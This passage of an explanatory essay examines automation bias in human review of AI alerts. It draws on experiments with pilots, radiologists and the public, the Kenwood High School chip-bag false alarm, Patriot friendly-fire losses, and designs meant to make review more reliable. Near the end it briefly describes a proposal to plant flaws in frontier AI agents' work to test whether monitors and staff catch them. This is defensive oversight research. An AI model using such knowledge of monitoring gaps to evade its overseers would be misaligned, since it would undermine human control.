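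Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) said that the gap between the two groups should cause alarm about cockpit design. But the students with the aid responded correctly to 83 of the 88 ordinary events, compared with 72 for the others, which more than made up for their extra errors. Anyone who had to choose between having the aid and going without it would have been right to take it. The students showed bias when they failed to check the aid against instruments that were never wrong.

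The students guessed that the aid announced 81% of events, but it announced 94%, so too much faith in its reliability doesn't explain their errors. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both types, which suggests that they had handed the job to it without believing that it was perfect.

In a second experiment, with 144 students, people followed an average of 3.25 of six wrong instructions. Having a partner to help watch the screen made no difference, nor did the word "Verify" beside each instruction.

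Professional pilots make these errors too. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of highly automated aircraft fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Making some of them more accountable for their performance had no significant effect. However, pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. This analysis was done after the fact, so careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable. Pilots also tended to "remember" readings that would have confirmed the automation's message but had not been there. If gun-alert reviewers do the same, their later accounts won't be a reliable record of what they saw.

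### Doctors and wrong suggestions

Reading medical images is closer to reviewing alerts, because the doctor sees the image together with a program's assessment of it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the other 40 suggestions, 12 were wrong.

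| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the misleading cases right. The drop reflects more than the harm from wrong suggestions, because right suggestions probably raised the figures in the first column.

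The radiologists did not always follow the machine. If the first column refers to the 28 right suggestions among those 40 mammograms, the least experienced group rated about 62% of the 40 correctly, while copying every suggestion would have scored 70%. This group followed much of the wrong advice and rejected a fifth of the right advice. The most experienced group scored about 71%, barely better than copying.

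*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, warns against applying the figures directly to practice because the radiologists were responding to a simulated system rather than one in clinical use.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a test in which nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery, on 20 brain scans, both with and without a program's marks. Some marks were false alarms. Inexperienced readers called the scans with false alarms unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the marks, but in only 7 with them. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. The very experienced readers clearly resisted the false alarms better than the inexperienced ones, though 30 readings per group are too few to prove that experts are immune.

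Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) also report smaller effects in *Stuck on Suggestions*. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with a program's estimate beside each image. The experts did better overall with the program, but about 7% of the time they replaced a correct first answer with an incorrect one after wrong advice. Under time pressure this was no more frequent, but the errors were larger. Some of the 7% may not be due to the program, because people sometimes give different answers when they estimate the same image twice.

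An estimate can also move only part of the way towards the advice. Researchers often measure this as the weight of advice:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}$$

The weight given to advice runs from 0, when the expert ignores it, to 1, when the expert adopts it completely. If an expert first says 40%, the program says 60% and the expert settles on 50%, the weight is 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues found, using a related statistical model, that the program's number influenced the final estimate almost as much as the expert's own first estimate did. Giving the two similar weight is sensible if they are about equally accurate and their errors are independent. But a reviewer of gun alerts can't settle on a value in between, because the alert either goes to the school or does not.

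### Aircraft, cadets and the public

Many reviewers have much less training than doctors to help them judge a machine's advice. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or an enemy. People had seven or ten seconds to answer. They then usually received advice, from either an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right or wrong.

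People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. After AI advice, those with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers 20% of the time, compared with 25% for those with somewhat more and 16% for those with the most. This suggests that a little familiarity can make people more inclined to follow a machine. These rates include changes from wrong answers to right ones, so they measure how much the advice influenced people, not how many errors it caused.

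Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They counted only rounds in which the picture contained enough information to check the advice. The survey respondents followed wrong AI advice in 9.0% of these rounds, and the cadets did so in 3.9%.

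Those percentages understate how persuasive the wrong advice was, because the AI was right in about half of the rounds. Kahn and colleagues estimated that when the advice was wrong, the public followed it 18.2% of the time and the cadets 8.3%. The cadets were also better at the task, with 77% correct in practice rounds against 52% for the public, so they had more reason to trust their own answers. The gap in following wrong advice remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores. Military training may explain it, but the surveys were three years apart and the cadets were volunteers.

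### The effort of correcting a suggestion

People may also let an error pass because rejecting it takes more work. As evidence, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment with 2,784 people, reported in *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025). Participants saw tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Under each table was a figure that an AI system had supposedly extracted, and they had to say whether it was correct. Half of them only had to mark a wrong figure as wrong, while the others also had to enter the right one.

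The extra work of entering the right figure made people less willing to overrule the machine, whether it was right or wrong. They let more errors through but also rejected fewer correct suggestions, so their accuracy did not fall. It was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared in a fuller statistical analysis. A form to fill in after every rejected gun alert might therefore lead reviewers to approve more false alerts set off by snack bags, but also keep them from carelessly dismissing a few real ones.

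Among the 1,230 participants who had answered questions about their attitudes at least a week earlier, those with a favourable view of AI let more errors through than sceptics did. A bonus for the most accurate tenth made no meaningful difference, though it was only £0.75.

### Experts at their own work

In most of these experiments, nobody suffered if a participant was wrong. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) suggests that this explains much of the disagreement between studies. It found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine used paid online workers for tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend, and two others gave experts a task that wasn't part of their job. The evidence of bias was much weaker when experts did something resembling their real work, as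 they did in all four studies that found no bias.

This reading is plausible, but it rests on a small number of studies, and Ziadeh and Knoche did not test it directly. The mammogram experiment doesn't fit it well, because the radiologists were doing a familiar professional task and the wrong suggestions still had a large effect. Real cases also bring pressures that experiments leave out, such as fear of blame. An analyst who rejects an alert about a real gun may face far worse consequences than one who forwards a false alert about a clarinet.

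### Distrust after a visible error

People can also overrule a machine too often, a tendency researchers call algorithm aversion. Beck and colleagues cite a 2015 paper by Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey, who found that people who have seen an algorithm make a mistake become reluctant to use it, even when it does better than people overall.

Absurd errors might be especially likely to make reviewers lose trust in a classifier. A radiologist can still trust a program that misjudges a faint shadow, but an analyst who sees one label a snack bag as a gun may conclude that it understands nothing. That conclusion would help the analyst reject the next false alarm over a snack bag, but it would be dangerous if it also led the analyst to dismiss a blurred picture of a real gun.

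But errors don't always make people distrust the machine. Beck and colleagues made the first three suggestions wrong for half of their participants and right for the others, and this had no meaningful effect on how people treated the next seven. Some people may have kept their trust because they didn't notice the early errors.

Kahn and colleagues report that the public rejected correct AI advice in 45.1% of rounds and cadets in 44.4%, and conclude that aversion was much more common than automation bias. These figures are hard to accept because the advice was right in only about half of the rounds, so people would have had to reject roughly nine out of ten correct recommendations. They say they counted only advice that contradicted a person's first answer, but the totals are about what one would expect if they had counted all the easier rounds with AI advice. Many of the people counted as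 rejecting correct advice had probably already given the right answer and had nothing to change.

The same paper gives a real example of the danger. In 1988 the USS Vincennes, an American warship, shot down an Iranian airliner. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, overruled it.

### Why two can do worse than one

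People who follow some wrong advice and reject some right advice may end up less accurate than the machine alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) examines how common this is by combining the results of 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as in most human review.

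Hedges' g is the difference between two average results divided by the typical spread of results, with a small correction for sample size. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.23). When people were better than the AI, the combination did better than either alone (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54).

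A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Let h and r again be the person's and the machine's accuracy, and assume that their errors are independent and that the final answer is wrong whenever both are wrong. Let s be how often the person picks the right side when exactly one of them is right. Then

$$\text{combined accuracy} = hr + \left[h(1-r) + r(1-h)\right]s$$

Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment in which people had to recognise fake hotel reviews. People alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 69%. According to the formula, people picked the right side in about 60% of the disagreements. If they had always sided with the AI, they would have been right in 69% of the disagreements and matched its overall accuracy. They did worse because they overruled it too often or on the wrong reviews.

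The same experiment also had people classify photographs of birds. The AI again scored 73%, but people scored 81% alone and 90% with its help. By the same calculation, when only the person or only the AI was right, people chose the right answer about 86% of the time. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust themselves and when to trust the machine, while people who are bad at it can't.

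Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) found something similar with language models in *Confirmation bias*. They reanalysed an earlier study in which people using a chatbot answered hard questions better than either did alone. Much of that success may have come from people giving their own answer when they knew it and accepting the chatbot's when they didn't. In one of their own experiments, people researched a model's answers online and became more confident in them, including the wrong ones. Checking doesn't help much if the person can't recognise what would prove the answer wrong.

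The averages from the 106 experiments hide large differences between tasks. Using the better of two measured scores as the solo result also slightly favours it, because chance will have raised some of the winning scores. But the pattern has held up in newer research. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to collect and analyse results from 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of them in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) and worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from the minority of experiments that also tested the AI alone. The newer analysis excluded simple classifiers, so it is less relevant to gun detectors than the earlier one.

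For alerts about unlike things, the bird example is a better comparison than the hotel review example, because a person shown a clear picture of a snack bag is more accurate than the detector that flagged it. The detector may still be far better than any person at getting through a million clips, but the relevant comparison is their accuracy on the alerts.

### Whether people also accept obvious errors

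Most of the wrong advice in these experiments was hard to recognise. Radiologists disagree about how suspicious a mammogram looks, and the false alarms in the brain scans included harmless variations in the shape of an artery that resemble an aneurysm. These errors confuse things that look alike. None of the experiments asked people to check a suggestion that confused things as unlike as a clarinet and a rifle, so their error rates may not hold for such cases.

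Some evidence suggests that people catch more errors when the errors are easier to see. In the emissions experiment, people caught 82% of misspelt figures, such as those with two digits confused, and 77% of figures taken from the wrong cell of the table. They caught only 31% of errors that could be spotted only by understanding the reporting rules. Ziadeh and Knoche note that when a case is clear-cut, people may decide from the data without looking at the machine's prediction. A sharp enough picture of a snack bag would be a clear-cut case.

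18% of the misspelt figures got through, although the correct number was in the table above. The cockpit experiment is more worrying. It isn't hard to see whether a gauge is in the red zone, and students without the aid missed only 3% of the six critical events. But students with the aid followed about 65% of its wrong instructions.

In the cockpit, the students received an instruction in one part of the screen and had to look at another part to check it, while also steering. An analyst reviewing an alert receives it together with the picture, so checking takes less effort. The analyst's situation would be more like the students' if the software showed a large red "GUN 90%" and a small picture that the analyst had to click to enlarge.

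In the earlier worked example, a reviewer went along with the machine 40% of the time without checking and was wrong on 5% of the images they did check. For obvious errors, the 5% would fall close to zero but the 40% might not change, in which case about 40% of those errors would still get through. The 40% was invented, and the real figure will depend heavily on how often the machine is correct. The cockpit aid was right 94% of the time, whereas Omnilert's monitors rejected 96% of the objects that its software flagged in Baltimore County. Even if every object the monitors accepted was harmless, they accepted only about 4% of the false alarms, so people who see false alarms all day evidently do overrule the machine.

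Reviewers may also defer to a machine that can sense things they cannot. A reviewer can easily reject a camera alert about a water bottle in plain view. But the Wi-Fi system at Hempfield looked for weapons inside bags, so a guard who saw only a closed backpack had no evidence to contradict an alert. Trusting the alert would then be reasonable, at least until somebody opened the bag, even if a binder had set it off.

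## Whether the reviewer's decision takes effect

A reviewer can recognise a false alarm and reject it within minutes but still fail to stop the response to it. The argument for human review therefore has a fifth premise, that the reviewer's decision takes effect. This premise was false in the best-documented case of a snack bag mistaken for a gun.

### The alert at Kenwood High School

Baltimore County's schools began using Omnilert's gun detector in November 2023. WYPR's *Baltimore County schools roll out new gun detection system this week* (2023) reported that the district had tried metal detectors in three schools but found them too expensive, at about $132,000 per entrance, and too hard to staff. A district representative said "seconds matter", and the plan from the start was to send Omnilert's alerts to school administrators, school resource officers (police officers assigned to schools)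 and the county police at the same time.

On the evening of 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was outside Kenwood High School with three friends after football practice, eating from a bag of Doritos. The software flagged him as possibly holding a gun. Omnilert's monitoring staff, whose service costs the district $560,000 a year according to Matthews, looked at the image first. A company spokesperson told The Baltimore Banner that the image "closely resembled a gun being held", so the staff had "verified and forwarded" it to the district within seconds, with a short video and the camera's location.

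The district's joint statement with the police, Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), gives the official timeline:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues the alert for review |
| 7:05 to 7:06 p.m. | The district's executive director of school safety, a school safety manager and a facilitator from the county police review the alert and cancel it |
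| 7:17 p.m. | Kenwood's principal reports the alert to the school resource officer, who calls the local precinct because it is after school hours |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first police officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

According to *Baltimore County school gun detection system mistook a bag of chips* (Griffin, 2025), Allen had by then finished his snack and put the bag in his pocket. Allen said officers pointed their guns at him, handcuffed him and searched him. They found the bag.

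The argument for human review depends on reviewers acting as the three officials who cancelled the alert did. They had enough information to recognise the error, looked carefully, and overruled both the software and Omnilert's staff within two minutes. But the rejected alert still brought armed police, so it counts as accepted in the earlier formula for errors that get through.

### What the inspector general found

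Maryland's inspector general for education investigated complaints about the system and reported in November 2025. According to The Baltimore Banner, fifteen people received the alert, five from the school system and ten from the police department. The principal, Kate Smith, opened the alert as a text message, followed a link to the video and paused it to enlarge the picture. Investigators found that someone using a phone to zoom in on the student's hand could overlook the text message announcing the cancellation. Smith told them she noticed that message only after watching the video, trying to contact safety staff and speaking with the police, who said officers had already cleared the grounds.

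This explanation is plausible but incomplete. Eleven minutes passed between the cancellation and Smith's call to the resource officer, which is a long time to spend looking at one video. If she opened the alert late, the cancellation may already have been on her phone, and we would still need to know why she read only the alert.

The district told investigators that it had trained principals and other administrators in person before switching the system on. It provided no attendance logs, so the investigators couldn't verify this. They found that the district had held only a few meetings about the alerts and had trained nobody individually.

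The central safety office had plenty of practice at cancelling alerts, because fewer than 1% of the thousands of alerts since 2023 had required the police, but a principal probably had little. Assuming 3,000 alerts spread evenly over the district's 165 schools, a principal who saw only their own school's alerts would have seen about 18 in two years.

The inspector general also concluded that the software had responded to the position and angle of Allen's hand, rather than to the chip bag itself. His hand was near his hip and held an unidentified item that stuck out slightly beyond his fingers. Omnilert had put more emphasis on the bag, mentioning its colour and the lighting as well as the way Allen held it. The two accounts are compatible, since the item was the bag, but neither establishes which features raised the score and set off the gun alert. To find out, somebody could run the software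 on copies of the image with the bag painted out or the hand moved.

The inspector general found no racial bias, reasoning that the software detects objects and does not use race or gender. That reasoning is insufficient because a program can raise more false alarms for one group than for another without using race as an input, for instance if its training images showed one group with guns more often. Comparing false-alarm rates between groups would be a better test. Allen, who is Black, was with other Black students, and his grandfather, Lamont Davis, still believes that race played a part. Davis also asked whether the principal would have reported the alert if the boys had been white. Neither a finding about software nor the experiments in which people mistook tools for guns can show what influenced one principal.

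The number of cameras is uncertain. WYPR reported more than 6,000 in 2023, the district said in October 2025 that the system uses over 7,000, and the inspector general reported 9,500 a month later. Growth may explain the increase after 2023, but probably not the difference between the last two figures. The inspector general may have counted every school camera, and the district only those connected to Omnilert. If so, about a quarter of the cameras could film a gun without raising an alert.

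### The students' lawsuit

On 17 November 2026 Allen and his three friends, Yui-Osa Ogbeide, Devon Thompson Jr. and Keith Winfield III, sued Omnilert, the county, its school board and individual school and police officials. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law represents them. Its press release *Lawyers' Committee Files Lawsuit on Behalf of Black Students Detained and Searched* (2026) cites the 90% probability and accuses almost everyone involved, from Omnilert's staff to the police, of missing or ignoring clear evidence that there was no gun.

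The complaint, as summarised on the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's case page, *Omnilert*, alleges that Omnilert's reviewers missed the error. It also alleges that more than ten minutes after the cancellation, the principal sent a screenshot of the original alert, without checking whether it was still active, to the resource officer, who forwarded it to the police. The Baltimore Focal's *Lawsuit* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, six police cars had surrounded the students by 7:21, two minutes before the district says the first officer arrived. The complaint also quotes a text message in which Smith told staff that it had been "a bag of chips", with four crying-laughing emojis.

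According to Simpson's (2026) account of the complaint in *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun*, the eight officers who came had not seen the cancellation. Several had their guns drawn, and the officers handcuffed and searched all four students. When they found no weapon, one remarked, "It's the Omnilert." If the quotation is accurate, at least one officer knew by then that the report had come from the software, though the remark doesn't show whether anyone knew on the way to the school.

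No court has ruled on these claims. Omnilert acknowledged in 2025 that its staff had passed the image on, but denied that this was a mistake. Its spokesperson told Griffin that the object "still looks like to most people like one", meaning a gun. Allen, who had been shown the image by police, said that it looked like a bag of chips. Omnilert has not shared the image with the press, citing its privacy policy. The best evidence about the image is how quickly three officials cancelled the alert, which suggests that the image and the video together contained enough to rule out a gun.

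Omnilert's staff may have been unsure and forwarded the image as a precaution, as ZeroEyes' analysts may have done with the clarinet. If so, telling a principal that a person "verified" the alert could easily mislead the principal into thinking that the person saw a gun.

After the students sued, Omnilert apologised to them and said that what they went through "should not have happened". WCBM's *Students sue Baltimore Co. schools and AI company* (2026) quotes the statement, in which the company also defended the system. Omnilert said that missing a real gun is the worst possible outcome. It also said that the district's staff had cancelled the alert within about two minutes and everyone who received it had been notified, and that this "is exactly why human review matters".

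The district declined to comment on the lawsuit. It had earlier said that the inspector general's report affirmed the district's account, and that it would adopt the report's recommendations, which include reviewing how many people receive alerts. The police said in 2025 that officers had responded "appropriately and proportionally" to the information they had. Davis told the Banner that his grandson was in therapy and avoided the benches where the police had found him. The students want damages and a court order barring the county from using Omnilert, or anything comparable, until it has adequate procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff.

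### How a cancelled alert reached the police

According to the district's statement, its safety office acts as what Baum and Laux call a gate. If the office validates an alert, it notifies the police, and if it cancels the alert, nothing more happens. But the alert also goes to other administrators and staff, only "for awareness" according to the district, and any of them can call the police without going through the safety office. At Kenwood, Omnilert's staff allegedly missed the error. The safety office caught it and cancelled the alert, but the alert then reached the police by a route that the cancellation did not block.

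Cancelling an alert changes its status in Omnilert's system and sends a message to the people who received it. If the principal did forward a screenshot, the cancellation would not have updated that copy. The alert began as a picture with a probability attached, but the first officer to arrive was responding to "a report of a suspicious person with a weapon", which included neither the picture nor the uncertainty. WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* reports the inspector general's related point that the district loses control over an alert once the police are involved.

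The police department had the correct information. Its facilitator had helped cancel the alert, and ten of the fifteen recipients worked there. But when the resource officer called the precinct, nobody connected the call with the cancellation.

The number of recipients matters because each of them is a possible path to the police. Suppose that n people besides the reviewers receive an alert, each has a chance m of overlooking its cancellation, and anyone who overlooks it has a chance f of calling the police. If they act independently,

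$$P(\text{a cancelled alert reaches the police}) = 1-(1-mf)^n$$

With m at 1%, f at 5% and 12 such recipients, the chance of an armed response is about 0.6%, or six for every 1,000 cancelled alerts. With two recipients, it is about one in 1,000. These numbers are invented and probably too high, since Kenwood is the only publicly known case among the district's thousands of alerts. But even a procedure that fails on average once in 3,000 cancelled alerts has about a 63% chance of failing at least once over 3,000 of them.

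Charles County, also in Maryland, sends Omnilert's alerts only to its security team. Its director of school safety, Jason Stoddard, told Griffin that principals "are not security experts" and that his district had had no false positives. The second claim is hard to take literally, because he also described contacting parents whose children turned out to have been playing with toy weapons. He may have meant that no false alarm had led to a police response. Charles County is also much smaller than Baltimore County, so it would have had fewer chances for errors.

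When alerts go to more people, a principal who recognises a real gun can still call the police if the safety office wrongly cancels the alert. Closing this second path would have protected the students at Kenwood, but it would also make the safety office's mistakes harder to correct.

### One minute to decide

At Kenwood, at least 15 minutes passed between the cancellation and the arrival of the police, even on the lawsuit's timeline. Other reviewers have far less time. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both airmen, Kevin Main and David Williams. The battery's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar.

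The Royal Air Force held a board of inquiry, and Britain's Ministry of Defence published a summary of its findings in 2004. The crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when the symbol for an anti-radiation missile appeared on the screen, heading towards them. The battery sent an electronic signal that a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, but got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and fired in self-defence.

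Much had gone wrong before that minute began. The board found that the computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were too broad, because they covered models from around the world instead of the threat Iraq was known to pose. The crew had been trained to react quickly and trust the system, and their training had not concentrated on recognising false alarms. Some of their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they knew less than they should have about what else was in the air.

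A Tornado carrying two people is very different from a missile, but the crew had only a symbol and a track to judge by, so they could not see the error at once. In this respect the case is more like the Wi-Fi alerts about closed backpacks than the chip bag. It also shows the opposite problem with the fifth premise from the one at Kenwood, where a correct decision had no effect. In Kuwait, a wrong decision took effect before anyone could correct it. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the aircraft's path would have changed and the system would probably have reclassified it. But waiting would have been a serious risk if the missile had been real.

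How serious classification errors are depends partly on how common enemy missiles are relative to friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance and published a summary in 2005. During the main fighting, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and Patriot batteries engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles. Suppose the system correctly identified all nine and mistook a friendly aircraft for a missile on only one sortie in 10,000. That would produce about four false classifications, so nearly a third of the "missiles" would be friendly aircraft. If the enemy fired no anti-radiation missiles, every classification of a target as one would be false. The board called the system's operation largely automatic, said that the crews had learned to trust the software, and recommended more involvement and control for operators.

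On 2 April 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), the officer in charge had not yet decided to shoot. After the loss of the Tornado, crews kept their launchers on standby so that the system could not fire by itself. When a false track of a ballistic missile appeared, the officer ordered the launchers to "ready" in case the threat was real. But the system was still in automatic firing mode, so the crew could not ready the launchers without also allowing it to fire, and it fired.

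### Where the blame falls

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when a complex automated system fails, the nearest operator can take the blame despite having had only limited control over what happened. This protects the reputation of the technology and the organisations behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by collapsing in a crash.

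One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, in which a valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. When a light on the control panel went out, the operators thought the valve was closed, but the light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Early explanations focused on the operators' errors. At Kenwood, a cancellation in Omnilert's system similarly showed that the safety office had made a decision, but not whether the principal had read it.

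Elish's idea partly fits Kenwood. By defending the technology and promising to retrain staff, the district blamed the staff, above all the principal, who had not chosen the number of recipients or designed a text message that hid its own cancellation. The district first gave a different account. Griffin's article, drawing on the district's spokesperson, says that Smith "followed protocol" by alerting the resource officer. If that was the protocol, the procedure was at fault. If the protocol was to contact the safety office first, as the district later said, Smith broke it, but the district can't show that it ever trained her to follow it.

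But Smith had more control than the operators Elish has in mind. She, rather than the software, called the police, eleven minutes after the cancellation. She could have kept trying to reach the safety office first, although that would have been risky if the gun had been real. Not all the blame has fallen on her. The inspector general criticised the procedures and the way staff received alerts, and the students are suing the company and the county as well as individuals. A lawyer for the students told The Baltimore Focal that Smith has not publicly apologised and still works at the school.

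The Patriot crew had much less control, with about a minute to decide and little information beyond the computer's classification. The British board of inquiry found that the crew had followed the rules for self-defence, and it traced the loss to the computer's criteria, the training, the communications and the failed identification of the aircraft. The Defense Science Board also looked mainly at the system. Elish's pattern, which would have put the blame on the crew, therefore doesn't always hold, at least when investigators look beyond the last person to act.

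Elish's description of who gets blamed fits the Uber operator in Tempe better than it fits either of them. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for criminal charges against Uber, and in 2020 they charged the operator with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation. She is a weaker example of someone with little control, because she could have watched the road instead of her phone. However, Uber had designed the car to give her almost no warning.

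## Arrangements that make human review more reliable

After the Kenwood alert, the district promised to retrain its staff. Researchers and some employers have instead tried changing the reviewer's task, the information on the screen or the mix of cases.

### Deciding before seeing the machine's answer

Reviewers may be more willing to overrule a machine, as the fourth premise requires, if they have already formed their own view. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this idea with 199 people online in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). For each photograph of a meal, participants picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and a replacement for it. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it recognised and suggested replacements. In a quarter of the questions, it missed the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, although this was visible in the photograph.

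Some people saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others were given one of three designs that Buçinca and colleagues call cognitive forcing: they had to answer first and could then change their answer, had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click to see it.

| | Right ingredient, all questions | Right ingredient when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
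| Suggestion and explanation at once | 56% | 8% |
| Cognitive forcing | 57% | 27% |

The forcing designs more than tripled the share of wrong AI suggestions that people corrected, but people using them still did much worse on those questions than people without the AI. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that answering before seeing the AI's suggestion is better than a delay. People also found the designs more complex, and gave the worst ratings to those that reduced over-reliance most.

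People who answer before seeing an AI's answer can stick to their own mistakes. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) examined 206 cases in which a person's first answer differed from an AI's. People switched to the AI's answer 82% of the time when they had been least confident and 36% when they had been most confident. Confidence still made a difference after the analysis accounted for who was right. These figures come from only 27 people.

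*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) describes an arrangement in which human reviewers never see the AI's answer. A person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person decides. The researchers simulated this by recombining decisions people had already made in ten datasets, on subjects such as skin cancer and faked videos. The arrangement was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, but it needed the second person in 22% to 49% of cases.

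When the AI was wrong, however, the arrangement was about 12 points less accurate than ordinary advice. The arrangement corrects a wrong AI answer only if both people get the case right. If each is right with probability h, independently of the other, the chance of a correction is h². That is 49% when h is 0.7 and 98% when h is 0.99, so the weakness should matter much less for a clear picture of a snack bag than for a hard diagnosis.

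Hiding the detector's answer from reviewers is difficult in gun detection, because reviewers who receive only alerts know that the detector flagged every picture. The company would have to mix in unflagged pictures, and adding one for each alert would double the work. Breast screening avoids this problem because radiologists look at every image anyway. In the study described in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, two radiologists read the images without seeing the AI's results. Images that the AI scored above a threshold went to a consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had flagged them, and this worked better than conventional reading.

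### Explanations

In the meal experiment, people who received an explanation with each suggestion corrected only 8% of the errors. Explanations are supposed to give reviewers something to check, which would help with the second premise, but Buçinca and colleagues think people rarely examine each one and instead take its presence as a sign that the system is competent.

The experiment had no group that received suggestions without explanations, so it can't show whether the explanations did any harm. In Berger and colleagues' data, expert dermatologists were no more accurate with explained advice than with plain advice. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) tested decisions about tutoring and found that wrong suggestions misled people whether they came with a label alone, with written reasoning or with highlighted text.

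Arguments against the model's answer may help more. Recchia and colleagues had some people read a language model's arguments for both possible answers to a question before they talked to the model. This made them more accurate when the model's answer was wrong, but not overall.

*Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) cites earlier research in which explanations reduced over-reliance because they made checking the answer easier than doing the task alone. But easy checking isn't sufficient. In the meal experiment, people could have compared the list of recognised ingredients with the plate, but most did not notice what was missing.

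For a gun alert, a caption such as "long object at shoulder height" only repeats what may have misled the detector. A sharp, enlarged image and the ten seconds of video before the alert would be more useful to a reviewer, since they might show a student taking a clarinet out of its case. However, watching the video would delay the alert.

### Planted test items

Airport screeners almost never see a real bomb, which makes it hard to keep looking carefully. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, in which software inserts a stored X-ray image of a weapon into the image of a passenger's bag, records whether the screener reports it, and tells the screener that the weapon was a test. *How realistic is threat image projection for X-ray baggage screening?* says that many countries require this and that airports also use the results to identify screeners who miss too much.

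The same method could make guns more common among the alerts that people review. Adding 100 stored pictures of guns to the 1,009 alerts from the million video clips would raise the share that show a gun from 0.9% to 9.8%, for about 10% more work. A similar rise in Fleck and Mitroff's experiment cut misses by more than a third among volunteers without a correction key, so the extra work could be worthwhile.

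Real weapons are so rare that it is hard to prove projection helps screeners find them. Some projected images also look unrealistic, so a screener could learn to spot flaws in the image instead of the weapon, much as a classifier can learn a shortcut.

Projection also gives employers measurements they would not otherwise have. A newsletter from CASRA (2018), a Swiss security research group, describes a study of such data. When the workload was high, screeners' detection rate dropped by 2% after ten minutes and then fell faster. An airport could use results like these to schedule breaks. However, measuring one screener's detection rate accurately requires many test items. A screener who finds 18 of 20 could have a true rate from about 68% to 99%, while finding 180 of 200 narrows the range to about 85% to 94%.

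Planting known machine errors among the items reviewers check measures how often they reject such errors. *EduPanel* (2026) did this with an AI system that rates teaching videos. Experts disagreed with 44% of the planted wrong ratings and with 10% of the correct ones. They caught 29% of ratings that were two points off and 55% of those that were four points off, the largest errors. Judging a lesson is more subjective than identifying an object, so these rates may not apply to gun alerts.

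Planting items among the alerts does not test what the detector misses. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes a broader test for companies whose AI agents do research and programming, where less than 0.01% of the agents' activity reaches dedicated human safety review. The company would plant flaws throughout that activity and count those that neither the automated monitors nor the staff caught. A school could similarly have someone carry a replica gun past its cameras when the building is empty. If reviewers then cancelled the alert as a drill, the school could also check whether everyone who received it learned of the cancellation. The police would have to know beforehand.

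### Sending only some cases to a person

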